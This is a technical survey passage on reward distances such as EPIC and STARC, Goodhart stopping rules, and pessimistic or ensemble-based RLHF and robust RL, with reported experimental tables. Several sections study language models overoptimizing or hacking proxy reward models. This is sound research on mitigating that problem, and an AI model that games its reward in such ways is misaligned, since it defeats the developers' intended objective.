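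### Why EPIC has neither property

The weather bonus shows why EPIC is not sound. Suppose one reward adds a fixed amount for each delivery, another subtracts the same amount, and both include the bonus. The two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other and regret is 100% of the range. Both EPIC forms keep the bonus, however. If the bonus's standard deviation is 100 times that of the delivery part and the two are uncorrelated, the correlation between the rewards is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01. A larger bonus brings the distance as close to zero as we like, while regret stays at 100%. The general proof likewise scales down two opposite rewards and adds the same large component to both, choosing one that redistribution could remove.

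EPIC still gives a weaker bound. Whenever J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · ‖R1‖ · D(R1, R2),

where D is the EPIC distance. This does not contradict the example, because ‖R1‖ includes the bonus. When the bonus makes the distance small, it makes ‖R1‖ large, so the bound can still allow the loss of everything the robot could earn from deliveries.

EPIC's bound has one advantage in that the same U works for every environment with the same states and actions. With STARC, the designer must recompute the distance whenever the dynamics change.

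Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC is not complete with a pair of rewards like the earlier one with the values 1 and 0.5 swapped. The two rewards rank all policies the same way under any dynamics, so there is never any regret. But shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other, so the EPIC distance between them is positive.

### Tests in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures, including variants of EPIC and DARD, track regret. They generated 192 environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, where each action could lead to only a few states. In each environment, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards. For each pair, they moved from the first reward to the second in 16 steps and compared the first reward with the reward reached at each step, which gave 49,152 comparisons in total.

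For each comparison, they found the optimal policy for each reward and measured how much it lost under the other reward, as a share of the range. Regret was the average of the two losses. The table gives the correlation between distance and regret when the same norm is used for both the unit and the metric. L1 is the sum of absolute values, and the weighted norms weight each transition by its probability, so they ignore impossible transitions.

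| Canonical form | L2 | L1 | Weighted L2 | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.615 | 0.598 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With the L2 norm, which the original EPIC and DARD use, VAL does clearly better. Almost all of the improvement comes from averaging over next states. Without that step, using values from the real environment instead of EPIC's imaginary one raises the correlation only from 0.778 to 0.782. Much of EPIC's shortfall seems to come from impossible transitions, since its correlation reaches 0.823 when the norm ignores them.

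These environments favour VAL because the researchers drew a separate random reward for every transition, including those that could not occur. VAL has less redistribution to remove from a hand-written reward that depends only on the current state and action. The comparisons also come in groups of 16 that share an environment and a pair of rewards, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would.

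VAL beat EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of unit and metric, but the choice of norm mattered about as much as the choice of canonical form. With a normalised reward, VAL's correlation ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, so some metrics with the full theoretical guarantees did worse than the original EPIC. Without normalisation, VAL's correlation was at most 0.171. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from VAL without averaging over next states, which is not a STARC metric. The experiment did not include the minimal L2 form or the range of returns as a unit, so it does not show how well either works in practice.

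### The Reacher test

In the second experiment, Skalse and colleagues used Reacher, the simulated robot arm from the DARD tests. They could only estimate the distances in this environment, so they trained a neural network to learn V for the random policy and estimated the norms from random samples of transitions. They compared four rewards with the true one, using the L2 distance between normalised rewards, which ranges from 0 to 2.

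| Reward | Exact or expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are far off. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the method sums absolute values, so all noise adds to the distance. That would explain the first row but not the last, where the estimate is too low. Independent errors in V are a more likely explanation, because they make any two rewards look less related and so move every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. Estimates like these can rank candidate rewards but are no use in the regret bound, where a distance of 0.90 between equivalent rewards would suggest a large possible loss when the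 true loss is zero.

### Measuring the effect of a wrong assumption

Researchers have mostly used STARC distances to prove how much harm a mistake can do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) applies them to systems that infer a reward from a person's behaviour. Such a system must assume how the person chooses actions, and the assumption is usually somewhat wrong. The system is ε-robust to a particular error in this assumption if the inferred reward stays within STARC distance ε of the true one.

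A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality is robust if the person is Boltzmann-rational for a slightly different reward. For small ε, a system that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any alternative, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) also uses a distance between rewards to measure error when the output of learning is a reward for later use. This measure need not be symmetric, which suits regret, since optimising R2 when R1 is true can cause more regret than optimising R1 when R2 is true.

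### When to stop optimising a proxy

The most direct use for worst-case choice is in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023). Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a proxy reward that only approximates the true one. Karwowski and colleagues sampled pairs of true and proxy rewards in small grids, trees and random environments, and rescaled returns so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimising the proxy beyond some point lowered the true return.

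They explain this with the geometry of occupancy measures. Training starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the projected true reward is less than 90° from the projected proxy, the true return rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and has to turn and follow it. The proxy return still rises, but more slowly, and the true return may now fall. Each further turn slows the proxy return's rise again and adds to the risk that the true return falls.

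Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy R1 and the true reward is at most θ. Training produces policies π0, π1, π2 and so on, with occupancy measures η0, η1, η2 and so on. The rule is to stop at the first policy πi where

( J1(πi+1) − J1(πi) ) / ‖ηi+1 − ηi‖ < sin(θ) · ‖MR1‖.

MR1 is the projected proxy. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of movement through the polytope, which equals ‖MR1‖ · cos φ, where φ is the angle between the next step and the proxy. A true reward at angle θ from the proxy can be at an angle of φ + θ from the step. If φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ, the step can lower the true return. If θ is 30°, training should stop when the proxy's rate of gain falls below half of its maximum.

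Before training stops, no step lowers the return under any candidate reward within the angle θ, so the final policy is at least as good as the starting one whichever of these candidates is true. This guarantee requires neither a zero point nor a unit for the candidates, because it depends only on the sign of the difference in return between two policies under the same reward. Shaping or rescaling a candidate doesn't change that sign.

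Karwowski and colleagues also state that, if the proxy's rate of gain keeps falling, the stopping point has the best worst-case return of any policy on the training path. This stronger claim depends on how the candidate rewards are normalised. If shaping makes one candidate the worst case everywhere, and the return under it would keep rising after the stopping point, maximin would favour training further.

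They then extend the method to a search over all policies. The candidates are all rewards within an angle θ of the proxy whose projections have the same length as the proxy's, which fixes the unit. The maximin policy maximises

J1(π) − tan(θ) · ‖MR1‖ · ‖η‖ · sin(angle between η and R1).

The second term penalizes the part of the occupancy measure η that is perpendicular to the proxy, and the penalty grows with the uncertainty θ. The proof replaces each candidate's return with the inner product of η and the projected reward. If the projection removes shaping, as it must for the angle to be a STARC metric, the return and the inner product differ by a constant that can vary between candidates. In that case, the method uses the zero point of the minimal L2 form, which may not be the return of any policy.

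In the experiments, the stopping rule always prevented the true return from falling, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was about 44% on maps with a cliff and about 30% on ordinary grids, and it was smaller when θ was small. The rule stops as soon as the return could fall under any candidate reward, even if it would still rise under most of them. It also relies on the designer's value of θ. If the true angle is larger, the outcome can be as bad as optimising the proxy without limit.

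### A bound based on correlation

Liu and colleagues derive a similar objective from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy. Let P be the proxy, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the states and actions that policy visits. Their method chooses the policy π that maximises

r · E[P] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[P]²).

E[P] is the average of P over the states and actions that π visits, and χ² measures how much π's visits differ from the reference policy's.

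The formula comes from scaling each candidate reward like the proxy and writing it as r · P plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with P. In the worst case, the remainder penalises every departure from the reference policy that P does not account for. As in the angle-based objective, the first term rewards progress along the proxy and the second penalises movement in other directions.

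The zero point here is the reference policy's return. Liu and colleagues prove that the objective is a lower bound on how much the new policy improves on the reference policy under the true reward, in units of that reward's standard deviation. The bound holds only if the new policy stays within the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

They compared their method with occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. In tasks such as traffic control and pandemic response, their policies had better worst-case returns. This is partly by construction, because they tested with the same r they had used in training, and had picked the r that gave the best worst-case result. In a more independent test on those two tasks, they sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Over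 a wide range of correlations, their main method's returns were higher on average and varied less than ORPO's.

Shaping the proxy or the true reward can change r, although it does not change the angle between projected rewards. A designer could prevent this by applying VAL, with the reference policy as π0, to both rewards before computing the correlation. Each reward would then have a mean of zero over the states and actions that the policy visits, weighted by discounted frequency.

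## Worst-case training against reward models for language models

Shaping also causes problems when developers train a language model on human preferences, because the people who supply the data only compare responses and don't score them individually. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. A reward model can be badly wrong about responses unlike those in its training data, so some developers train against the worst case over several plausible reward models.

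### What comparisons determine

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 is

σ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A one-point lead means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where y+ is the response the person preferred and y− the one they rejected. This formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the fit. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two rewards equivalent if they differ by such a function, and shows that both lead to the same optimal policy.

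Adding a shift f(x) that depends only on the prompt x is potential shaping in a one-step problem. The prompt is the starting state, the response is the only action, and the episode then ends. Since the potential must be zero at the end, shaping with Φ adds −Φ(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. Any shift f is therefore shaping with Φ = −f.

Suppose reward model 1 scores responses A and B at 2 and 1, and reward model 2 scores them at 5 and 7. The lowest score is 2 for A and 1 for B, so the raw worst case favours A. Now suppose a reference response to the same prompt scores 1 under model 1 and 6 under model 2. Subtracting the reference scores leaves A with 1 and −1, and B with 0 and 1. The lowest score is now −1 for A and 0 for B, so the worst case favours B.

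The Bradley-Terry model does give rewards a unit, since a one-point difference in reward is one unit of log-odds. But this unit depends on how consistently people choose, as it does with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

### A reference vector for pessimistic learning

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards of the form θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a known vector of features. They estimate θ from comparisons and take as candidates all the values of θ in an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the comparisons tested and wide in the others. If a policy has average features φπ, its worst case is

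(φπ − v)·θ̂ − f·‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φπ − v)‖.

Here f sets the size of the ellipsoid, Σ summarises the feature differences in the data, and λ is a small constant. The vector v sets the zero point of the reward, much as the training features do in inverse reward design.

Zhu and colleagues explain the need for v with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them tests only the second feature, because the first is the same for both. If v is zero and λ is 0.01, the penalties are 10.05f and 10f, almost entirely because of uncertainty about the first feature, which cannot affect the choice. If v is (1, 0), the penalties fall to 0.995f and 0. As λ shrinks, the penalties with v at zero grow without limit, while those with v at (1, 0) stay at or below f.

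Subtracting v can change the pessimistic policy, although Zhu and colleagues remark that it does not change the resulting policy. Their remark is true when θ is fixed. Suppose f is 1 and the first response has an estimated lead of 0.5. With v at zero, the first response wins by 0.45. With v at (1, 0), it scores 0.5 − 0.995 = −0.495 against 0 for the second response, so the second wins. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data, which makes the policy less likely to depart from common responses.

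They also require the entries of θ to sum to zero. When there is a single prompt and one indicator feature per response, this means that a policy that picks responses uniformly at random has a return of zero.

Their theory shows an advantage for pessimism. In one four-response example, a policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used to fit that reward. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

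### How a baseline becomes an imitation loss

Zhu and colleagues' formula needs linear rewards. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, drop that restriction and score a policy π by

min over r of { η·( E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, y0)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) ) + L(r) }.

The response y comes from π and y0 from a baseline policy. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. L(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons, so it penalizes rewards that fit poorly without excluding any.

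They justify the baseline by noting that comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Without it, the minimum would have no lower limit, because subtracting any amount from every score leaves L(r) unchanged and lowers the policy's return by that amount. If scores cannot be negative, as in their theory, the minimisation would lower each candidate's scores until its worst response scored 0.

The baseline also makes the method easy to run. Under some conditions on the set of rewards, the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter, so the policy can be optimised first for a fixed r. The best policy is then

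π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its return after the KL penalty is β log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Subtracting the baseline's reward from β log Z(x) cancels the log Z(x) terms and leaves −β log(π_r(y0|x)/π_ref(y0|x)). The minimisation over r therefore becomes a minimisation over policies of

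L + ηβ·E[ −log π(y0|x) ],

where L is now the loss that Rafailov and colleagues use in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The added term is the ordinary loss for training a model to imitate text. Whichever policy sets the zero also supplies the responses to imitate.

Liu, Lu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, because the guarantee requires the data to cover the baseline. In a small example, three responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is that someone preferred a to b. DPO reduces the probability of b to zero but can leave half the probability on c. The added term moves all the probability to a.

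In their main experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts. With GPT-4 as judge, the new method beat DPO in 56% of 150 comparisons, and in 54% with a second model and dataset. Either result could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about eight percentage points. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the method scored 7.38 against 7.28 for DPO, and 7.92 against 7.69 with the second model. They did not compare baselines, so these results do not show whether preferred responses are a good choice of zero.

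Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) derive the same kind of loss differently in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. They allow only rewards under which a fixed calibration policy has an average return of zero. Among these, they choose the reward that best fits the data, with a penalty on its highest achievable return. The constraint fixes only the average over all prompts, so scores for individual prompts can still shift as long as the shifts average to zero. These shifts are harmless here because the policy does not affect which prompts it receives. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a version that subtracts the calibration policy's return instead of constraining it.

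On multiple-choice science questions, DPO's accuracy fell markedly after 1,000 training steps, while Cen and colleagues' method kept its accuracy. Their published AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores don't measure the effect of worst-case training, because they come from an online version of the method that reverses the sign of the penalty to encourage exploration.

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) propose POWER, which keeps the baseline but replaces the KL penalty with a form of entropy that gives long responses less weight. They also test DPO with the imitation term on 8-billion-parameter models. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

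| Data and starting model | DPO | DPO with imitation | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 18.5% | 18.3% | 29.6% |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 40.9% | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.5% | 19.1% | 23.7% |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 44.2% | 46.0% | 46.9% |

The imitation term lowered the score in three of the four settings. POWER did better than both alternatives in all four, but it uses the same baseline of preferred responses as DPO with imitation, so the choice of baseline cannot explain its advantage over that method.

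Rashidinejad and Tian also identify a weakness of these methods. Suppose the starting model already favours an excellent response that appears only once in the data, where it loses by chance. They construct a case where DPO with imitation then has at least about a 10% chance of ending up more than 0.1 worse than the starting model. POWER can lose more than 0.2. Setting the reward's zero by the preferred responses in a dataset therefore does not prevent the trained model from being worse than the starting model. Their remedy gradually adjusts the labels of rarely compared pairs so that training barely changes how strongly the model favours either response. This raised POWER's scores in all four settings, by 2.0 to 3.6 points.

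### The zero point in direct preference optimization

DPO represents a reward as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This picks one member of each equivalence class, namely the reward left after subtracting

β log Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β),

where the sum runs over all responses. The quantity subtracted is β log Z(x), the best return possible on that prompt after the KL penalty. Under DPO's form of reward, the best policy therefore has a penalised return of zero, and any other policy π has a return of −β·KL(π‖π_r).

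When the return includes the KL penalty, maximin over several DPO rewards chooses the policy that minimises the largest KL divergence from those rewards' optimal policies. This is also the minimax regret choice. Maximin chooses a different policy when returns are measured as improvement over a fixed baseline policy.

The table applies four zero points to responses A and B. It assumes that the reference model gives each response half the time and that β is 1. The fourth column takes the worst case after averaging each reward model's scores over the policy's responses. The last column takes the lower score for each response before averaging, which is more cautious.

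| Zero point | Model 1 for A, B | Model 2 for A, B | Probability of A (average first) | Probability of A (lowest first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2, 1 | 5, 7 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Reference response | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Reference model's average | 0.5, −0.5 | −1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| DPO | 0.38, −0.62 | −1.43, 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

With raw scores, model 1 is always the worst case, so training produces model 1's optimal policy. If each reward model's scores are first shifted so that the reference model averages zero, any move towards A lowers the score under model 2 and any move towards B lowers it under model 1, so the resulting policy matches the reference model.

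DPO's form also matches the earlier canonical forms when a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is then the prompt plus the text so far. From the equations in Cen and colleagues' token-level treatment, the DPO reward for a token is

r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the best return from s onwards after the KL penalty. This is potential shaping with no discounting. Value-adjusted levelling also uses a value function as the potential, but it takes the value of one fixed policy, while DPO uses the value of each reward's own optimal policy.

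*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that β log p(y|x), with no reference model, can also represent every equivalence class. The choice between this form and DPO's doesn't change how a single reward ranks responses, but it can change which response has the best worst case across several rewards. For example, if the reference model gives A 90% of the time, the lowest scores under DPO's form are −0.49 for A and −0.93 for B, so A is better. Without the reference model, they are −2.13 and −1.31, so B is better.

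### Ensembles of reward models

Ensembles are the most direct form of worst-case training for language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trains several reward models and combines their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves computation by using one network with several output heads, each trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and takes the minimum of their scores.

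Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty fixes a zero point for the scores. A constant in a network's final layer cancels out of every comparison, so the Bradley-Terry loss never corrects it. Unless developers centre the scores first, initialisation alone can determine which model is the worst case. The scores can also drift by different amounts on different prompts. This drift matters more for an ensemble than for the baseline methods, because an ensemble takes its minimum separately for each response, before any averaging over prompts.

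The variance penalty has the same problem. In the two-response example, the average minus half the variance is 2.4 for A and −0.5 for B with raw scores. With the reference response's scores subtracted, it is −0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. The plain average favours B in both cases.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centres each model before taking the minimum. It works with an ensemble of DPO policies π1, π2 and so on, and defines the worst-case reward as

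β · min over ℓ of [ log( πℓ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − ζℓ(x) ].

The term ζℓ(x) is the average of the same log-ratio over responses to x in the part of the dataset held out from model ℓ. Any offset that depends only on the prompt appears in both terms and cancels. The zero point of the reward is therefore an estimate of the return of the policy that produced the data. It is set separately for each prompt because a minimum over individual responses requires this.

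This average exists only if the prompt appears in the data held out from that model. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 comparisons and almost as many prompts, so most prompts occur only once. A model trained on such a prompt's only comparison has no held-out responses to average, although the other models do. Developers could instead sample a few responses to each prompt from the reference model and subtract their average score. This would estimate a different zero, the reference model's return, but it would work for every model and every prompt.

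Centring cannot correct an error that all the models share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) found that reward models that perform similarly on familiar data can give very different scores once a language model is trained against them. Ensembles reduced the resulting reward hacking, and worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning seeds. Some kinds of hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes.

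*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on its average converges to the optimal policy for the models' mean reward. If the models' errors cancel out, this policy is also optimal for the true reward. But if the models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the policy closer to the biased optimum. Taking the minimum doesn't remove a shared bias either, because if every model's score for a response contains the same error, so does the minimum.

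### The worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies maximin to groups of people with different preferences, so that training serves the worst-off group. In a small experiment, the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text. The trained model wrote text that was both positive and concise.

In worst-case training, a shift in one group's scores can determine whose preferences count. If raw scores for the majority are 10 points higher than those for the minority, the minority is the worst-off group however well the model serves it. Measuring each group's gain over the same baseline policy removes this effect.

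The unit is harder to settle. Suppose the majority prefers response A to a baseline response 88% of the time and is indifferent between B and the baseline, while the minority prefers B to the baseline 73% of the time and is indifferent between A and the baseline. If the model gives A with probability p and B otherwise, the expected gains, in log-odds, are about 2p for the majority and 1 − p for the minority. Maximin sets p to 1/3. If the minority also preferred B to the baseline 88% of the time, its gain would be 2(1 − p), and p would be 1/2.

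The minority therefore gets more influence when its choices are less consistent, and its share rises from a half to two-thirds. We cannot tell from comparisons whether its members care less about the difference or just label less carefully. Rescaling each group's gains so that its best possible gain is 1 would give equal shares in both cases, but it would count a mild preference as much as a strong one.

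### Rewards correlated with a proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng take as candidates all the rewards that have a given correlation r with a proxy, so they need no finite ensemble. In their general formula, every candidate has the same mean M and standard deviation V under the reference policy. M is that policy's discounted return, scaled to an average per step.

The worst-case return of a policy π is V·b(π) + M, where b(π) is the objective given earlier for M = 0 and V = 1. The best policy would stay the same if M and V could vary between candidates, as long as every combination remained possible. The worst case would always have the lowest M, and varying V would scale gains and losses by different amounts, but the policy with the highest b(π) would still be best. Offsets cause problems in an ensemble because each model has one particular offset.

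The method penalises departures from the reference policy more heavily than ORPO does, but it penalises only the part of the departure that the proxy does not explain. When the proxy is scaled to unit variance, the penalty's weight relative to the proxy's is √(1 − r²)/r for this method and √(1 − r²) for ORPO. At r = 0.4, these are 2.29 and 0.92.

Liu, Sun and Zheng searched over values of r and chose 0.3 for traffic control, 0.7 for pandemic response, 0.9 for glucose monitoring, and 0.4 for both a tomato-watering grid and an RLHF task. In the RLHF task, a 70-million-parameter model provided the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model the true reward. Training against an ensemble of reward models improved only a little on the reference policy under the true reward, and gave a lower worst-case return than the new method. As in the other tasks, this worst-case advantage is partly by construction.

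The worst-case results also leave out the cases in which the worst case is unbounded, which occur when a policy reaches states and actions that the reference policy never visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng excluded these trajectories and reported their frequency separately. More thorough training of the network that estimates departures from the reference policy made ORPO's policies reach such states and actions much less often.

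A second version of the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many implausible candidates. It did best when the worst-case reward used the features in the proxy, but did worse when the true reward included other features. In the pandemic task, for example, the proxy covers infections and the severity and smoothness of restrictions, while the true reward adds a political cost. The general version's performance fell very little in the same test.

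Adding a constant to every score for a prompt can still distort r in a one-step RLHF problem. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally among three responses to each prompt, and the proxy scores them 1.22, 0 and −1.22, with a standard deviation of 1. The true reward adds 3 to every score on half the prompts and subtracts 3 on the rest. It ranks the responses to each prompt exactly as the proxy does, but its standard deviation is 3.16, so r is only 0.32. At this r, the method chooses the best response two-thirds of the time and the second-best one-third. It would always choose the best response if r were above 0.87. Subtracting each prompt's average under the reference policy from both rewards raises r to 1 and avoids this unnecessary caution. Removing differences that depend only on the prompt from the uncertainty set would also avoid it.

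## Shaping-aware robust reinforcement learning

In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and colleagues remove shaping from the uncertainty set by putting every candidate reward in canonical form before taking the worst case. They believe they are the first to do so. They report higher returns on eight simulated tasks and state a theorem that canonicalization leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged. The theorem relies on a convention about the starting state, and that convention excludes the only kind of shaping that affects maximin.

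### Robustness as regularisation

Reward-robust learning starts from a single base reward r. Its uncertainty set contains every candidate reward r̃ with Ω*(r − r̃) ≤ ε, where Ω* measures discrepancy and ε is the adversary's budget. This ties the candidates' zero points to that of the base reward. If a designer shapes the base reward and rebuilds the set around it with the same Ω* and ε, every candidate's return shifts by the same amount and the maximin choice stays the same.

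Searching such a set for the worst reward takes a lot of computation, but a formula often gives the answer. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a reward-robust problem is equivalent to an ordinary one with a penalty on the policy. The penalty is the most by which the adversary can reduce that policy's reward. If the adversary can change the rewards in a state by a vector of length at most ε, the penalty there is ε times the length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for an even mixture of two, so the penalty favours policies that randomise.

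Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked in the opposite direction, from familiar penalties to the adversaries they imply. For a single decision, the expected reward minus (1/β)·KL(π‖π0) equals the worst case over all reductions Δ(a) in reward that satisfy

Σ π0(a)·exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1.

The adversary does best by subtracting Δ(a) = (1/β)·log(π(a)/π0(a)) from the reward for each action a. This lowers the reward for actions that π takes more often than the reference policy π0 does, and raises it for those π takes less often. For example, suppose two actions have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the values Brekelmans and colleagues use in their plots, with β = 1 and an even reference policy. The best policy takes the better action 57% of the time. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.139 and raises the other's by 0.161, so both become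 0.961 and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

This indifference has a general form. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, show that for a broad class of penalties the worst-case reward is

V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

for some function V of the state. On average over next states, this is a reward of zero shaped with the potential −V. Every policy has the same return under it, and it differs from a reward of zero only in its zero point. In the example, (0.961, 0.961) is equivalent to (0, 0). At the solution of these problems, the adversary's reward is therefore one that canonicalisation would reduce to nothing.

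Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give the corresponding result for entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's actions. They point out that the uncertainty set depends on the policy, because the discrepancy is averaged over the states the policy visits. The adversary knows which states the agent visits and can concentrate its changes there, so this is not maximin over a fixed list of rewards.

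An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards a uniform policy lead to the same optimal policy, but Brekelmans and colleagues show that they imply different adversaries. With the entropy bonus, the worst-case rewards in the example are both 1.654, higher than either original reward. The two regularized objectives differ by 0.693 (log 2) for every policy, so switching between them changes the guaranteed value but not which policy is optimal.

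### Projecting the candidates

Liu and colleagues argue that an uncertainty set around a base reward contains many rewards that differ only by shaping, and that an adversary can waste evaluations searching among them. In their example, the rewards of two actions differ by between 0.19 and 0.21. Finding the worst reward to within 0.001 takes about 20 evaluations if the adversary searches only over the difference, and about 16,000 if it searches over both rewards. The smaller search is valid only if the worst case depends solely on the difference.

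Their projection replaces each reward with the member of its equivalence class that has the smallest discrepancy:

Proj(r) = the r′ equivalent to r that minimises Ω*(r′).

Two rewards are equivalent here only if they differ by potential shaping, so rewards that differ by scaling or next-state redistribution are not equivalent. If Ω* is the squared L2 norm, the projection resembles the minimal L2 form from STARC, but it does not remove next-state redistribution. Liu and colleagues prefer to match Ω* to the uncertainty set, reasoning that the representative of each equivalence class should be small by the same measure that limits the adversary.

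Their main theorem states that, for every policy, the lowest return over the original set equals the lowest return over the projected set. Projecting every reward that an adversary tries would be slow, so they combine the theorem with the duality above. For the entropy and KL sets, the worst case over the projected candidates is

J(π, Proj(r)) + λΩ(π) − ε,

where Ω(π) is the entropy or minus the KL divergence, and λ sets its weight. Only the base reward needs projecting. For other sets defined in this way, they prove a similar lower bound. The budget ε subtracts the same amount from every policy, so the policy's caution depends on λ alone.

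The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first runs the current policy and uses the resulting data to train a small neural network to represent the potential Φ that minimises Ω*(r − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)). It then subtracts the shaping term from the rewards in the same data and updates the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm), including the entropy or KL term. The algorithm refits the potential every round because the discrepancy depends on the policy. Refitting adds 10 to 30 minutes to training runs that take 50 minutes to about five and a half hours. Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if the fitting problem is strongly convex, and acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for neural networks.

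### Reported results

The only experiment with an explicit adversary uses MiniGrid, a small maze-like grid. The agent loses 0.01 per step and receives 1 for reaching the goal, and the adversary can change the rewards by a vector of length up to 5. Each of the 300 policy updates follows 20 steps of the adversary's search. The projected version reached a substantially higher worst-case return than the standard one. The share of the adversary's movement that lay in shaping directions was close to zero in the projected version but persistent in the standard one.

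The other experiments compare PPO trained on the original reward with PPO trained on the projected reward. Five tasks use simulated robots, two are Atari video games (Seaquest and Pong), and in Adroit Pen a robot hand manipulates a pen. The table gives returns under the original reward, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Entropy: standard, projected | Gain | KL: standard, projected | Gain |
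|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905, 3,215 | 10.7% | 2,882, 3,249 | 12.7% |
| Walker2d | 2,862, 3,386 | 18.3% | 2,677, 3,577 | 33.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387, 1,626 | 17.2% | 1,583, 3,288 | 107.7% |
| Humanoid | 463, 506 | 9.2% | 373, 418 | 12.2% |
| Reacher | −5.98, −4.88 | 18.4% | −5.88, −5.17 | 12.1% |
| Seaquest | 604, 832 | 37.7% | 616, 840 | 36.4% |
| Pong | 14.4, 16.1 | 12.2% | 15.2, 17.9 | 17.3% |
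| Adroit Pen | 4,240, 5,085 | 19.9% | 4,434, 6,087 | 37.3% |

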